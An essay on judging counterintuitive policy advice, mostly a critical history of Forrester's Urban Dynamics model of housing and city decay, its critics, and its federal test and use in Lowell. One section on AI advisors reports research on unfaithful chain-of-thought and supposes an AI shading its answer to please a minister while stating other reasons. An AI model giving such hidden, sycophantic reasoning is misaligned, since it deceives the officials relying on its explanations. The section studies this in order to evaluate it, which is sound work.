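# Trusting Counterintuitive Policy Advice from Complex Models and AI Advisors

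## How simulation models and AI systems come to give surprising advice

Counterintuitive policy advice recommends the opposite of what informed people expected. A well-known early case is *Urban Dynamics*, a 1969 book in which Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented a computer model of a decaying American city. Many people who worried about such cities wanted more cheap housing for the poor. Forrester concluded that cities should have less of it and more room for businesses, because surplus housing attracts more people than the local jobs can support. *How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*, by Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson, traces the book, which caused a public row, to Forrester's work with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston who knew joblessness and poor schools at first hand.

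Governments have received surprising advice from models of population, energy and welfare, and officials now put policy questions to AI systems as well. A good model is useful partly because it can correct mistaken expectations, but a bad one can just as easily lead officials to abandon a sound expectation. To judge surprising advice, an official needs some idea of how it arose, and a very small model is enough to show how this can happen.

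### Stocks, flows and a car dealer

Forrester's method, system dynamics, represents a city or a company as stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as water in a bathtub or houses in a city. A flow is the rate at which the stock rises or falls. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, give the relation as simple bookkeeping, where S is the stock, I the inflow and O the outflow during period t:

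S(t) = S(t−1) + I(t) − O(t)

Government debt is a stock and the yearly deficit is a flow into it. The debt therefore keeps growing while the deficit shrinks, until the deficit reaches zero.

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start. Forrester used the example of someone running water, who watches the water level and turns the faucet in response, which changes the level. This is a balancing loop because it counteracts any gap between the level and the goal. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when a larger population has more births and so grows larger still.

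Balancing loops are usually harmless unless they contain a delay. Suppose a car dealer sells 40 cars a day and wants 400 on the lot each evening. A hailstorm wrecks 40 of the cars on the lot. Every evening she orders 40 cars to replace the day's sales, plus any shortfall from 400 or minus any excess. The cars arrive two days later. The last column of the table shows a calmer dealer, who corrects only half of the gap each evening.

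| End of day | Cars ordered, correcting the whole gap | Cars on the lot, correcting the whole gap | Cars on the lot, correcting half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 360 | 360 |
| 1 | 80 | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 40 | 400 | 380 |
| 3 | 0 | 440 | 400 |
| 4 | 0 | 440 | 410 |
| 5 | 40 | 400 | 410 |
| 6 | 80 | 360 | 405 |
| 7 | 80 | 360 | 400 |

The eager dealer orders the missing 40 cars twice, because the first replacements have not arrived by the evening of day 1. By day 3 she has too many, so she stops ordering, and by day 6 she is back where she began. Her stock swings between 360 and 440 cars indefinitely. The calmer dealer overshoots by 10 cars, returns to 400 on day 7 and stays within three cars of it afterwards.

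The example simplifies one that Donella Meadows, a systems scientist, worked through in *Thinking in Systems* (2009). In her version, a dealer faces a permanent 10 percent rise in sales, averages five days of sales before reacting, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order and waits five days for delivery. The stock swings up and down. Annoyed, the dealer reacts faster, making up shortfalls in two days rather than three, and the swings get much worse. When the dealer takes six days instead, the swings largely die away.

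### Three ways to misjudge a system

Forrester (1971) argued in *Counterintuitive behavior of social systems* that whole societies behave like this and that people's intuition misleads them about it. He described three behaviours.

Forrester thought that most interventions have little effect because feedback compensates for them. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues give the example of a police crackdown on illegal drugs, in which supply falls, prices rise, each sale brings more profit, and new dealers enter the trade. Forrester also held that a system has a few sensitive points where a small change matters a great deal, and that people who find one tend to push it the wrong way. The car dealer's reaction time is one such point. Short-run and long-run effects also often conflict. In *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models*, Sterman (1985) describes the drive from Dorchester to downtown Boston, which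 took half an hour before the highway building of the 1950s and 1960s. The new roads cut the time substantially, but they also opened the suburbs to settlement, and by 1985 the rush-hour trip often took half an hour or more again.

This account may not hold in general. Forrester drew it largely from models he had built himself, rather than from a count of how policies turned out. Policies that worked also leave no stubborn problem for a modeller to study, so a modeller's cases will include too many failures.

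The psychological half of the claim has better support. Cronin and colleagues gave 173 students in a graduate course at MIT a graph of people entering and leaving a department store over 30 minutes. About 95 percent could say when the most people entered and when the most people left. Only 44 percent could say when the store was fullest, which is the minute when the two lines cross, and 31 percent could say when it was emptiest. A common mistake was to pick the minute when entries most exceeded exits. The students had all taken calculus, and the problem contained no feedback or delay. In further experiments, simpler graphs, familiar settings and stronger motivation did not remove the difficulty. So Forrester had good reason to distrust unaided judgement about things that accumulate, but the experiments don't establish the much stronger claim that people usually pick the wrong direction on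 housing or jobs.

### Written models and mental models

Many people would rather not use computer models in decisions at all. Forrester replied that they already use mental models, the unwritten pictures of how things work on which people base their decisions. Anyone who votes for a housing programme, for example, has some picture of what it will do. On this argument, the choice is always between a written model and a mental one.

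Sterman argues that a mental model is flexible and can take in information that nobody has quantified. But its owner can rarely lay out its assumptions for others to inspect, and people are poor at working out what their own assumptions imply. A computer model's assumptions can be written down, and the computer derives their consequences without logical errors, however many factors interact. In practice, he adds, many models are so large and badly documented that nobody can examine them, and modellers often leave out whatever they cannot measure.

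The argument is right but incomplete, because it doesn't show whether a particular written model is better than an official's mental one, which is what the official most needs to know. A computer works out the consequences of false assumptions as reliably as those of true ones. A housing official may also know things about local landlords that no modeller asked about. Besides choosing between the two models, she can compare several written models, run a small trial, or wait.

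Working forecasters tend to combine a computer model's output with their own judgment. In 1982 the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress published a comparison of forecasts from three leading economic forecasting firms, with and without the forecasters' adjustments. With the money supply held fixed, the unadjusted model from one firm, Data Resources (DRI), gave an interest rate of 34 percent after ten years, which its forecasters had lowered to 7 percent. Their judgment was surely closer to the truth, but outsiders had no way to examine the reasoning behind the adjustment. A forecaster who overrides every surprising output also cannot learn from the model.

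### Checking the program and checking the picture

Analysts distinguish verification from validation, the standard terms used in *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guidance on sound analysis. Verification means checking whether the analysis is free of errors and meets its specification. For a model, this means checking that the program calculates what its authors intended. Validation means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough for a stated purpose.

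The car dealer's table passes verification because the arithmetic follows the ordering rule. Validation is harder because the rule assumes the dealer forgets the cars already on their way to her. If she counts them, she can correct the whole gap at once by ordering 80 cars on day 0 and 40 on day 1, and the lot returns to 400 on day 2 and stays there. "React more slowly" is therefore good advice only for a dealer who forgets those cars. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the surprising result depends on this assumption about her behaviour.

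In a sensitivity test, the analyst changes an assumption and sees whether the conclusion changes. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues ran one on a small model of welfare in New York State, in which extra help for families on welfare ended up increasing the number of families on welfare. The model assumed that when support services for people newly in work were overloaded, more of those people would return to welfare. When the modellers held the chance of return constant, the extra help reduced the numbers, as officials had expected. The original result could still be right, but it depends on whether overloaded services really do send more people back to welfare, which officials can investigate.

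Meadows suggests three questions for anyone evaluating a model's scenario. Are the driving factors likely to unfold this way? If they did, would the system react this way? And what is driving the driving factors? The last question concerns the model boundary, which separates what the model calculates from what it leaves out or takes as given. People probably forget this question most often, because a missing cause doesn't show up in the output.

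### Advice from a language model

People can also ask a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, whether a city should build more low-cost housing, and get an answer with reasons within seconds. Forrester published his equations, so a critic can find the one that links housing to migration, change it and run the model again. A language model's answer, by contrast, depends on an enormous set of numbers adjusted during training, and a reader cannot look up which of them bear on housing. The Government Analysis Function says that analysts usually treat AI models as black boxes, meaning that people cannot see or easily understand their inner workings, so it puts more weight on having subject experts validate the outputs.

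The natural substitute for equations is the model's own explanation of its answer. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines when this reasoning deserves trust. It is faithful if the question influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful if the question influences the answer through a shortcut that bypasses them. One test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the steps may not have produced the answer, even if they are plausible and agree with it.

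If an official mentions that the minister dislikes rent control, an AI advisor might change its answer to suit the minister but give only vacancy rates as its reason. Researchers have planted similar hints in test questions, and according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), reasoning models disclosed using them in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A long calculation is therefore probably a better record of how the model reached its answer than a few paragraphs defending a view on housing.

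*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a method that partly avoids this problem. The language model translates a question into a program, and the program produces the answer. Critics of the resulting policy advice can inspect the program and rerun it. They still won't know why the language model chose those assumptions, though the same is often true of human modellers.

### Five sources of a surprising result

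A surprising recommendation from a simulation or a language model may have any of five causes, and more than one can contribute to the same result. With a simulation, an analyst can often separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. With a language model, the analyst can reword the question or add a fact, but cannot be sure that everything else has stayed the same.

1. A true insight. The model has captured something real that people had missed. The forgetful car dealer really would do better to order less eagerly, and anyone can confirm it with a pencil.

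2. A doubtful structural assumption. The model may have the wrong causes, or leave out one that matters. In the 1970s the US government used an energy model called PIES that took economic growth as given. A complete embargo on imported oil therefore did no harm to the economy in the model. Its 1974 projection for 1985 had oil imports at 3.3 million barrels a day; Sterman put the real figure at about 5.5 million.

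3. A doubtful number. The causes may be right and their strength wrong. In 1979 analysts used the DRI model to ask what price would end US oil imports, which meant halving consumption. The model assumed that a 10 percent rise in price cut demand by only 2 percent. If that holds at every price, halving demand takes a price 2⁵, or 32, times as high, and the model's answer was indeed $800 a barrel. At that price the remaining half would have cost more than the entire national product. Sterman's point is that trying an extreme case would have exposed the number much earlier.

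4. An unstated objective. An objective is the measure of success by which a model's user, or an AI system, ranks policies. Sterman imagines a model that finds the cheapest sites for sewage plants along a river while meeting a water-quality standard. Unless someone has written fishing, recreation and wildlife into it, the model values them at zero. The resulting advice may look odd to a local angler even though every equation is correct, because the angler wants something else from the river.

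5. A plain error. Somebody mistyped a figure or wrote a faulty line of code. The US Forest Service built a huge land-use model in the late 1970s, and its staff needed months to clear the typing errors out of its data. Modern checks catch a lot of this but not all of it: Britain's Department for Education made a mistake in its school funding allocations for 2024–25 that its own quality assurance failed to detect.

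## Urban Dynamics and the advice to build less low-cost housing

Forrester began studying housing by accident. John Collins finished his second term as mayor of Boston on 1 January 1968 and became a visiting professor at MIT the next day. Polio had left him disabled, so he needed an office he could reach, and the vacant one was next to Forrester's. They talked about what had gone wrong in American cities, and in February Forrester began to build a model of a city.

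*The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974* (Wood, 2012), a critical history, reports that Forrester learned about cities from Collins and from a committee of property developers and businessmen who had helped Collins remake central Boston. Forrester used no statistics from real cities and relied on Collins to tell him whether the model was accurate. The committee already thought poorly of the federal anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s. Collins had run one of the country's largest redevelopment schemes, and almost half of Boston's population lived inside its renewal areas.

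The simulation results supported clearing slums and making room for business. This shocked housing reformers, but it can't have surprised the committee much, since Forrester had built the model from its members' views. Practical people may well know more about a city than a table of statistics can show, but because the model was based on their views, Forrester couldn't treat their agreement with the result as new evidence for it.

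### How the simulated city decays

The model has nine main stocks, three each for business, housing and people. The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer from the Computer* (1971) gives the typical lifespans. A new business becomes mature after about 12 years, starts declining after 20 more and lasts another 30. Homes begin as premium housing for managers. They pass to skilled workers after about 30 years and, 50 years later, to a group Forrester called the underemployed, mostly unskilled people with little or no work. The homes then stand for another 50 years. By these figures, a plot used for business becomes free after about 62 years and one used for housing after about 130.

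The simulation starts with empty land, and the city grows for a century until the land runs out. New businesses then have nowhere to build, because most existing buildings are too recent to be worth demolishing. As the existing firms age, they employ fewer managers for each worker, so skilled workers have fewer chances of promotion and the underemployed have fewer chances of becoming skilled workers.

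Meanwhile the housing ages, and more of it drops into the cheapest class every year. Cheap homes attract more underemployed people from outside the city than its ageing businesses can employ. Eventually some of the slums become bad enough to be worth replacing with businesses, and a small revival follows. But the new homes also age, each revival is weaker than the last, and after 250 years the city has settled into stagnation. Babcock (1970), in *Effect of the Supply of Low Cost Housing on In-Migration*, reports a 45 percent unemployment rate among the unskilled at that point.

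Forrester explained the end state by relative attractiveness. People keep moving to a city as long as it offers them more than other places do, and they stop when crowding, joblessness or bad services have cancelled its advantage. In the model he multiplied several factors together, each of them equal to 1 under normal conditions:

in-migration = normal in-migration × housing factor × jobs factor × other factors

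Babcock quotes a housing factor of 1.7 for a city with only three underemployed people for every four its cheap housing could hold, and a jobs factor of 1.6 for a city with only three for every four unskilled jobs. If a building programme raises the housing factor from 1 to 1.7, in-migration returns to normal only when the other factors, multiplied together, have fallen to 1/1.7, or about 0.59. Something else has to get worse for that to happen, such as jobs becoming scarcer or taxes rising. Forrester concluded that a city cannot change its overall attractiveness and can only choose which of its conditions are good and which are bad.

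The principle is respectable, since urban economists also assume that households weigh wages against the cost of land and travel until nobody gains by moving. But it describes the long run, and it holds only if people know about better places and can afford to move to them. Poor people often lack both the information and the money.

### The four programmes

Forrester simulated a series of programmes in the stagnant city, each for 50 years. Four resembled programmes the federal government was running or considering.

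Forrester first simulated a program that provided jobs for the underemployed, either on public works or through transport to workplaces outside the city. Unemployment fell at first, but more people moved in, and the city ended up with the same problem on a larger scale. Local taxes also rose, because in the model each underemployed resident costs more in policing and welfare than other residents do.

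Forrester generously assumed that the training programme cost the city nothing, reached 5 percent of the underemployed every year and turned all of them into skilled workers. Newcomers took up nearly all of the gain, and the extra skilled workers competed with one another for jobs and homes. A few more people moved up, but he still thought the programme was of doubtful value to the city.

Federal aid paid for better schools, health care and welfare. The underemployed moved up faster, mainly because of the schools. But after 50 years, the city had 8 percent more underemployed people and 9 percent more of them for each available job.

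Low-cost housing did the most damage of the programs simulated in Urban Dynamics. An outside government paid for it, so it cost the city nothing directly, and the building work provided jobs. The program aimed to house 5 percent of the underemployed each year, but shortages of land and labour held the average to 2.5 percent. The new homes took land that businesses could have used and attracted more people who needed work. The city's tax base shrank, and its taxes rose.

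Forrester's own remedy was to demolish about 5 percent of the slum housing each year without replacing it and let businesses have the land. In the simulation, jobs and tax levels improved and more of the underemployed became skilled workers. Cheap housing became scarce, which kept newcomers away.

Looking back in a 1989 speech, Forrester said that the major urban policies of the time ranged from neutral to highly detrimental, and that low-cost housing was the most damaging. Rebuilding Place in the Urban Space (2016), a blog on urban affairs, quotes him as saying that this was true both for the city as an institution and for its unemployed, low-income residents. Both claims matter for judging the advice, and the one about residents needs its own evidence.

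### URBAN1

The full model has about 150 equations, which makes it hard to see which of them produce the result. Two of Forrester's colleagues, Alfeld and Graham, published a small version called URBAN1 in 1976, and Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues adapted it for teaching. Its three stocks are business buildings, housing and population.

While land is plentiful, businesses attract more businesses and houses attract more houses. As the land fills up, business construction slows first and housing construction slows later, so homes keep attracting people after the number of jobs has stopped growing. The city ends up with both empty homes and too few jobs.

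Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues then added jobs from outside, as a government programme would, and ran the model with and without two feedback loops. In the first loop, people move in when work is easy to find. In the second, business construction slows when workers are harder to find. Without the loops, unemployed residents took the new jobs and unemployment stayed lower, but with them, unemployment fell and then climbed back to where it had been.

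A made-up city has 1,200 workers and 1,000 jobs, and the government adds 100 jobs. People move in until there are again 1.2 workers for each job. In the last row, businesses also respond by providing 40 fewer jobs than they otherwise would have.

| | Jobs | Workers | Workers per job | Workers without a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.20 | 200 |
| Both loops off | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1.09 | 100 |
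| Migration loop on | 1,100 | 1,320 | 1.20 | 220 |
| Both loops on | 1,060 | 1,272 | 1.20 | 212 |

An official who expects the result in the second row is reasoning logically from the assumption that few people will move because of the programme. Whether she is right depends on how many people move and how soon, which simulation can't determine.

URBAN1 also shows where the decay comes from. Its builders assumed that housing lasts longer than business buildings and is easier to build in a crowded city. When Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues removed both differences, the city no longer decayed, although unemployment still rose. They say this is almost impossible to see in the full model. A housing official can check these assumptions against her own city by finding out how long its buildings last and what its planning rules favour.

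Stonebraker (1972), in *A Simplification of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area*, cut the model from 150 equations to 81 and found comparable results for all 11 of the programmes that Forrester tried. So the advice comes from a few assumptions, which critics challenged, and not from a subtle interaction that only a large computer could find.

### Migration, suburbs and other cities

Babcock had analysed the model for his doctorate, and he thought its weakest assumption was that spare low-cost housing attracts unskilled people in large numbers. Forrester had made housing a slightly stronger attraction than jobs (1.7 versus 1.6) without giving any figures to justify it. Babcock reviewed the research on migration to find out whether surplus housing attracts people at all, which matters much more than the small difference between those two values.

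The evidence on whether housing affects migration was mixed. In a British survey, 80.5 percent of the workers who would consider moving if they lost their jobs said, without prompting, that housing would have to be satisfactory, and 61.7 percent said the same of pay and prospects. Among people who had moved to Kalamazoo, Michigan, 57 percent of the reasons they gave concerned work and only 4 percent concerned housing. The Venezuelan government built cheap rural homes to keep people from moving to city slums, but the homes had little effect on migration to a nearby city. American researchers had predicted migration between cities quite well from employment or wages, without using housing.

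Babcock concluded that a severe housing shortage keeps people out but a surplus doesn't attract them, which fits the evidence he had. He also said planners could safely ignore the risk of attracting people with new housing. That claim is too strong, because most of the studies he drew on had either asked people why they moved or left out housing. But the burden of proof was on Forrester, because he wanted cities to demolish homes.

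Babcock's other objection seems to me more damaging than the survey evidence. Forrester changed the policy in one city and held every other city constant. If all cities build low-cost housing at a similar rate, none becomes relatively more attractive, so the large influx of newcomers doesn't happen. Likewise, if all cities adopt Forrester's remedy and demolish cheap housing, none becomes relatively less attractive, and poor people have fewer places to live. Advice that works for one city because its neighbours don't follow it makes poor national policy, and the programmes Forrester criticised were national.

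The model also has no suburbs. As Wood points out, Forrester treated the city as a closed system inside a limitless environment, so his city can decline only from causes inside it. In the 1950s and 1960s, factories, shops and better-off families were leaving real cities for places a few miles away that often allowed no low-cost housing. A city can lose its jobs that way no matter how little low-cost housing it builds.

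Other critics changed the model and ran it again. Gray, Pessel and Varaiya (1972), in *A Critique of Forrester's Model of an Urban Area*, tried rent control, different values for key parameters and changes in how much labour businesses need. Forrester's standard run leaves out these labour changes, which originate outside the city. Babcock (1972), in *Assumptions In Forrester's Urban Dynamics Model And Their Implications*, adjusted the model to fit urban data and found that the final equilibrium changed. The sociologist Jaeckel (1972), in *Forrester's Urban Dynamics*, varied the assumptions about ageing buildings to see which controlled the outcome. He held that a model's predictions are only as credible as the assumptions that determine them.

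### Whose success the model measured

The physicist Leo Kadanoff accepted much of Forrester's model but questioned how Forrester used it. In *From Simulation Model to Public Policy* (1971), he argued that the main results follow from Forrester's goals. When Kadanoff ranked policies by how attractive they made the city to each group of people, he reached quite different conclusions.

The made-up city with 100 extra jobs shows how this can happen. With both loops on, it has as many workers per job as before and 12 more people without work, so by the city's own statistics the programme has failed. But 72 people have moved in, and 60 more people have jobs than before. If all the newcomers were unemployed before they moved, 60 fewer people are now unemployed nationwide. Forrester counted the arrival of poor people as a drawback, even though in his model they come only because the city offers them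 something better than they had.

In *Diagrammatic Abstractions*, a history of the model's diagrams, Ulak (2023) says that Forrester considered a city desirable if it was economically successful. That is a reasonable objective for a mayor who has to balance a budget, but a national housing department also has to count the people who would have moved in. Ulak argues that the diagrams hid political ideals of this kind behind an appearance of objectivity. Designers of AI systems that recommend policies also have to choose an objective, and they can hide it just as easily.

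Forrester had a fair answer to part of this. He cared about poor residents and judged programmes partly by how many underemployed people became skilled workers. It isn't kind to attract more unskilled people to a city where 45 percent of those already there have no work.

But his principle of relative attractiveness weakens the answer. If no policy can change a city's overall attractiveness, then demolition can't either. The poor people who stay get better job prospects and worse housing, and by the model's own measure the two cancel out. Only those who move up into skilled work are better off. The model doesn't count what happens to the people who lose their homes and leave, because it treats the world outside the city as limitless and ignores what happens there.

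### Replies, and a test by a sceptic

Forrester had called the book "more an opening of a subject" than a set of final results. Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"* quotes this caveat and objects that he still drew conclusions on the model's authority. Forrester also invited readers to change the equations, which was a real concession because anyone with a computer could do so. By 1971 his colleagues had added suburbs to the model, and the group kept its advice on housing.

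Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues defend the small model, URBAN1, by arguing that Philadelphia, Chicago and New York all grew, stagnated and declined, and that one could easily adjust the model to match any of them. This is weak support, because families moving to the suburbs would produce the same curve, and New York's population had recovered to a record high by 2000.

In *Urban dynamics*, written 25 years after Forrester's book, Alfeld still defended the model. He had directed the urban work in Forrester's group in the early 1970s, and he thought the state of American cities raised the question of how they might have fared if planners had adopted the model. *Urban Modeling Traditions*, more recent work in the same tradition by O'Neill, Rahmanadad and colleagues, makes the milder claim that building large amounts of low-income housing could worsen decline unless business growth balances it.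 This is much weaker than advice to demolish housing, and few of Forrester's critics would have disputed it.

The most useful test of the advice came from Jarzynka (2006), who supported housing assistance and set out to challenge the model in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester's Urban Dynamics*. She noticed that Forrester had put all cheap housing into one stock, including homes unfit to live in. The simulated city therefore had more cheap homes than poor households when the building programme began, so building more was bound to look unwise. When she moved the unfit homes into a separate stock, a shortage appeared, as in many real cities.

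Jarzynka also questioned a multiplier that made a city up to three times as attractive to the underemployed just for having a subsidised building programme. Most American cities had such programmes, with long waiting lists. Forrester had published no sensitivity test of the multiplier. When she removed its effect, fewer underemployed people came but the pattern of results stayed the same, which nobody could have known without running the test.

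With both changes in place, she simulated four housing policies over 50 years. HOPE VI was a federal programme that replaced the worst public housing with homes for people on a mix of incomes. Section 8 vouchers help poor tenants pay rent to private landlords.

| Policy | Forrester's model | Jarzynka's version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 5 percent of slum housing a year | Unemployment falls and more people move up | Very little changes |
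| Build homes for skilled workers | Less crowding, more unemployment | Less crowding, more unemployment |
| HOPE VI: clear 5 percent, rebuild 3 percent | Almost nothing changes | Unemployment rises |
| Section 8 vouchers for 2 percent of the underemployed a year | Almost nothing changes | Housing improves without harm to employment |

Jarzynka concluded, against her own inclinations, that her results mostly reinforced Forrester's. They did support his warning about building, since new housing for any income group still led to higher unemployment in her version. But slum clearance, his policy for reviving the city, did almost nothing once the model distinguished habitable homes from uninhabitable ones. The results differ partly because she cleared only the uninhabitable homes, while Forrester cleared cheap homes whether or not anyone lived in them. So the benefit in his version seems to have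 depended on removing homes that people were using.

Detroit was her hardest case. The city had built little public housing and had cleared slums to offer businesses large, well-connected sites, much as Forrester would have advised. The businesses didn't come, and by the 1990s Detroit had about 60,000 empty lots. Jarzynka could reproduce this by assuming that managers and skilled workers avoid cities with many poor people much more strongly than Forrester had supposed. She took the match as a sign that the model is robust, but she had no data for the strength of that aversion and chose a value that worked, so the match could equally be a sign that the model is flexible. Detroit is still evidence that available land alone doesn't bring employers back.

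### What later studies found

Forrester's argument assumes a surplus of cheap homes, so it may be right for Detroit but quite wrong for San Francisco. In a city with thousands of sound empty houses and few jobs, building more cheap ones is probably a waste of money. Nobody has tested the whole argument by randomly choosing which cities get low-cost housing, but economists have tested several of its steps.

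New housing attracts poorer people, at least over short distances. Asquith, Mast and Reed (2023), in *Local Effects of Large New Apartment Buildings in Low-Income Areas*, compared homes close to new market-rate buildings with homes slightly farther away and with homes near sites that developers built on later. Nearby rents fell by about 6 percent, and more people moved in from low-income areas. This is Forrester's mechanism at the scale of a neighbourhood, but people who move within a city don't add to its unemployment.

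Most of the people who benefit may already live in the area. When a household moves into a new home, it leaves an old one for somebody else, who leaves another, and so on. Jarzynka cites research from the 1970s in New York State that found the cheapest homes in these chains tended to go to people who already lived in the city, while households arriving from elsewhere had higher incomes. Mast (2023), in *The effect of new market-rate housing construction on the low-income housing market*, followed such chains for six rounds, starting from 52,000 residents of new buildings in large American cities. He estimated that a new building for 100 people eventually lets 45 to 70 people move out of neighbourhoods with below-median incomes. The people who move are usually better off, although Forrester called the passing of housing down to poorer people decay.

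Subsidised building also increases the housing stock by less than the number of homes built. Sinai and Waldfogel (2005), in *Do low-income housing subsidies increase the occupied housing stock?*, compared American towns and cities with different amounts of subsidised housing. On average, every three subsidised homes displaced two that private builders would have provided. This makes the programmes less useful to people who need homes, but a surplus also builds up much more slowly than the official count of new homes suggests.

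*Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard?* (Diamond and McQuade, 2019) examined how developments financed by the main federal tax credit for low-income housing affected the surrounding streets. It compared house prices very close to each site with prices slightly farther away, before and after construction. In low-income neighbourhoods, prices rose by 6.5 percent and crime fell. In higher-income areas with few minority residents, prices fell by about 2.5 percent. Forrester would have expected the most damage in poor districts, but the study found a benefit there. However, house prices don't measure employment, and higher prices can hurt nearby tenants if rents rise too.

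The effects on poor people are more mixed, and one study gives Forrester some indirect support. *The Effects of Housing Assistance on Labor Supply* (Jacob and Ludwig, 2012) uses Chicago's 1997 housing voucher lottery to compare similar families with and without vouchers. Among working-age, able-bodied adults, using a voucher reduced the share working or looking for work by 4 percentage points and cut earnings by about 10 percent. So vouchers may not be as harmless to employment as they were in Jarzynka's simulations. But this happens because a family with a voucher needs less income and pays more rent when it earns more, not because of migration or a shortage of land. The families also had considerably more to spend on other things, which employment figures don't measure.

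Demolition can help people too, if they get somewhere better to live. *Moved to Opportunity* (Chyn, 2018) compared children whose public housing in Chicago was demolished in the 1990s with children in nearby blocks that stayed up. The displaced families received vouchers and mostly moved to less poor neighbourhoods. As young adults, the displaced children were 9 percent more likely to have a job and earned 16 percent more. This supports clearing some of the worst housing, but not Forrester's policy, which relied on scarcity to keep poor people away.

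The children in Chyn's study also had a home to begin with. Jarzynka reports that by June 2003 HOPE VI had demolished, or planned to demolish, 76,393 homes and had built or renovated 44,871 to replace them. Many of the lost homes were in terrible condition, and some of the families who left received vouchers. The gap was still about 31,500 homes, when many cities had closed their waiting lists because too many people had applied.

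## The federal test of the urban model and its use in Lowell

The White House took an interest in Forrester's urban model almost at once. In February 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, wrote to praise *Urban Dynamics* and ask how the federal government might respond. Wood, who quotes the letter, suspects that Moynihan cared more about the conclusions than about how Forrester had reached them, since the new administration wanted grounds to attack the anti-poverty programmes. Many reviewers were hostile. Aaron Fleischer, who taught urban planning at MIT, complained that the book cited no data for the interactions it described and called it "entirely groundless".

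The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) then paid Forrester's group about $210,000 to test the model, make it more useful to city officials and apply it to Lowell, an old textile city north of Boston. Alfeld, who ran the project, wrote about it in 1995, still convinced that HUD had discarded a good idea. He remembered a two-year study, but Ulak, who worked from Forrester's papers at MIT, dates the contract to 6 October 1972 and gives its length as 18 months.

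The model's builders would test it, and an advisory committee from universities and city governments would judge the results. HUD insisted that the committee include some of the model's harshest critics. The department did not oppose urban models in general. According to a later evaluation published by HUD, it also supported models from the Urban Institute and the National Bureau of Economic Research.

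### The committee and the modellers

Alfeld says the committee members had trained in econometrics, which uses statistics to estimate from past data how strong each relationship is. They would not accept a relationship in the model unless published data or solid research supported it. Forrester had based the model mostly on what people with practical experience told him, so the committee rejected essentially everything in it.

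The modellers wanted the committee to suggest rival hypotheses, which they would put into the model to see what changed. Jim Hoben of HUD wrote back that if the committee thought a hypothesis was wrong but didn't correct it, "this isn't evidence that the hypothesis should stand". Forrester replied in June 1973 that the members had not spent enough time learning his method, and that many of their objections assumed the practices of other kinds of modelling.

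An econometrician and one of Forrester's colleagues would test the link between cheap housing and migration very differently. The econometrician would use figures from many cities to estimate how many more people arrive when there is spare cheap housing, with wages held constant. If the data showed no reliable effect, she would probably drop the link. Forrester's colleague would cut the link, run the model again and see whether the city still decayed. Mass and Senge defend the second approach in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*. They argue that a statistical test on a single equation shows whether the data are useful for measuring an effect, while running the model shows whether the effect matters to the result.

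They have a point, but an official needs both procedures because each tests something different. Cutting the link can show that the advice depends on the assumption that people move for cheap housing, but not whether that assumption is true.

Committee members also could not run the model themselves, because it needed a mainframe computer. Anyone with a rival idea had to ask the modellers to program it and explain the result, and the members did not trust the modellers to do that. Other critics, such as Babcock, got further because they could run the model on their own machines.

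Alfeld's account may overstate how little the two sides exchanged. The System Dynamics Society's list of the group's working papers records committee meetings in December 1972, April 1973 and August 1973. It also includes eight papers, each about an issue that reviewers had raised and HUD had helped to choose. Another paper tested the link between cheap housing and migration, which Babcock considered the model's weakest assumption. So the modellers did try to answer their critics, though by May 1973 Alfeld was also writing a memo about a contract dispute.

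Some of HUD's worries had little to do with statistics. Ulak reports that officials were concerned that the model left out the suburbs, and that some were uncomfortable with advice to demolish low-income housing where most residents were people of colour. In the end HUD decided that the group had nothing to offer and did not extend the contract.

The committee correctly found that the modellers had not supported their assumptions. It did not find that the model was wrong, and it left open whether a city that builds cheap housing ends up with more unemployment.

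### Lowell

Lowell's leaders had a more urgent problem, because unemployment in the city had been stuck at 12 percent. Alfeld describes the work in Lowell as running in parallel with the committee, but the city was working with the modellers well before the committee first met. The group was writing papers about Lowell in 1971, and *Lowell dynamics* (Schroeder, 1972), a master's thesis that Forrester supervised, had already applied the model there.

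The model impressed people in Lowell with its treatment of land. In the simulated city, construction slows as the land fills up, until new buildings can go up only where old ones come down. Disused mills and ageing factories covered nearly all of Lowell's land, so the advice was to save every possible site for employers.

The city followed this advice even when it meant giving up a building for a new high school. A defence firm had built Lowell's first new factory in more than twenty years, lost its government contract and put the building up for sale. After a year without a buyer, it lent the factory to the school board, which badly needed a new high school, and then offered to sell it cheaply. The board refused, arguing publicly that no industry could ever use the building if the school stayed. Six months later Wang, a computer company, bought it and moved 1,000 jobs there.

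The city council also encouraged existing firms to refurbish and expand, and inspectors strictly enforced the building code to slow housing decay. Alfeld admits that nobody could separate the model's influence from the other influences on the city's decisions, but says that those who worked there know it helped.

The committee was right not to accept this as proof. The school board's gamble succeeded, but if no company had come, the same decision would have left Lowell with an empty factory and a shortage of classrooms. Wang was then based in the next town, Tewksbury, so some of the 1,000 jobs may have moved only a few miles, which helps Lowell but does little for the region. Wang went bankrupt in 1992. If one employer can affect a city this much, the city's unemployment rate is a poor measure of whether a model was right.

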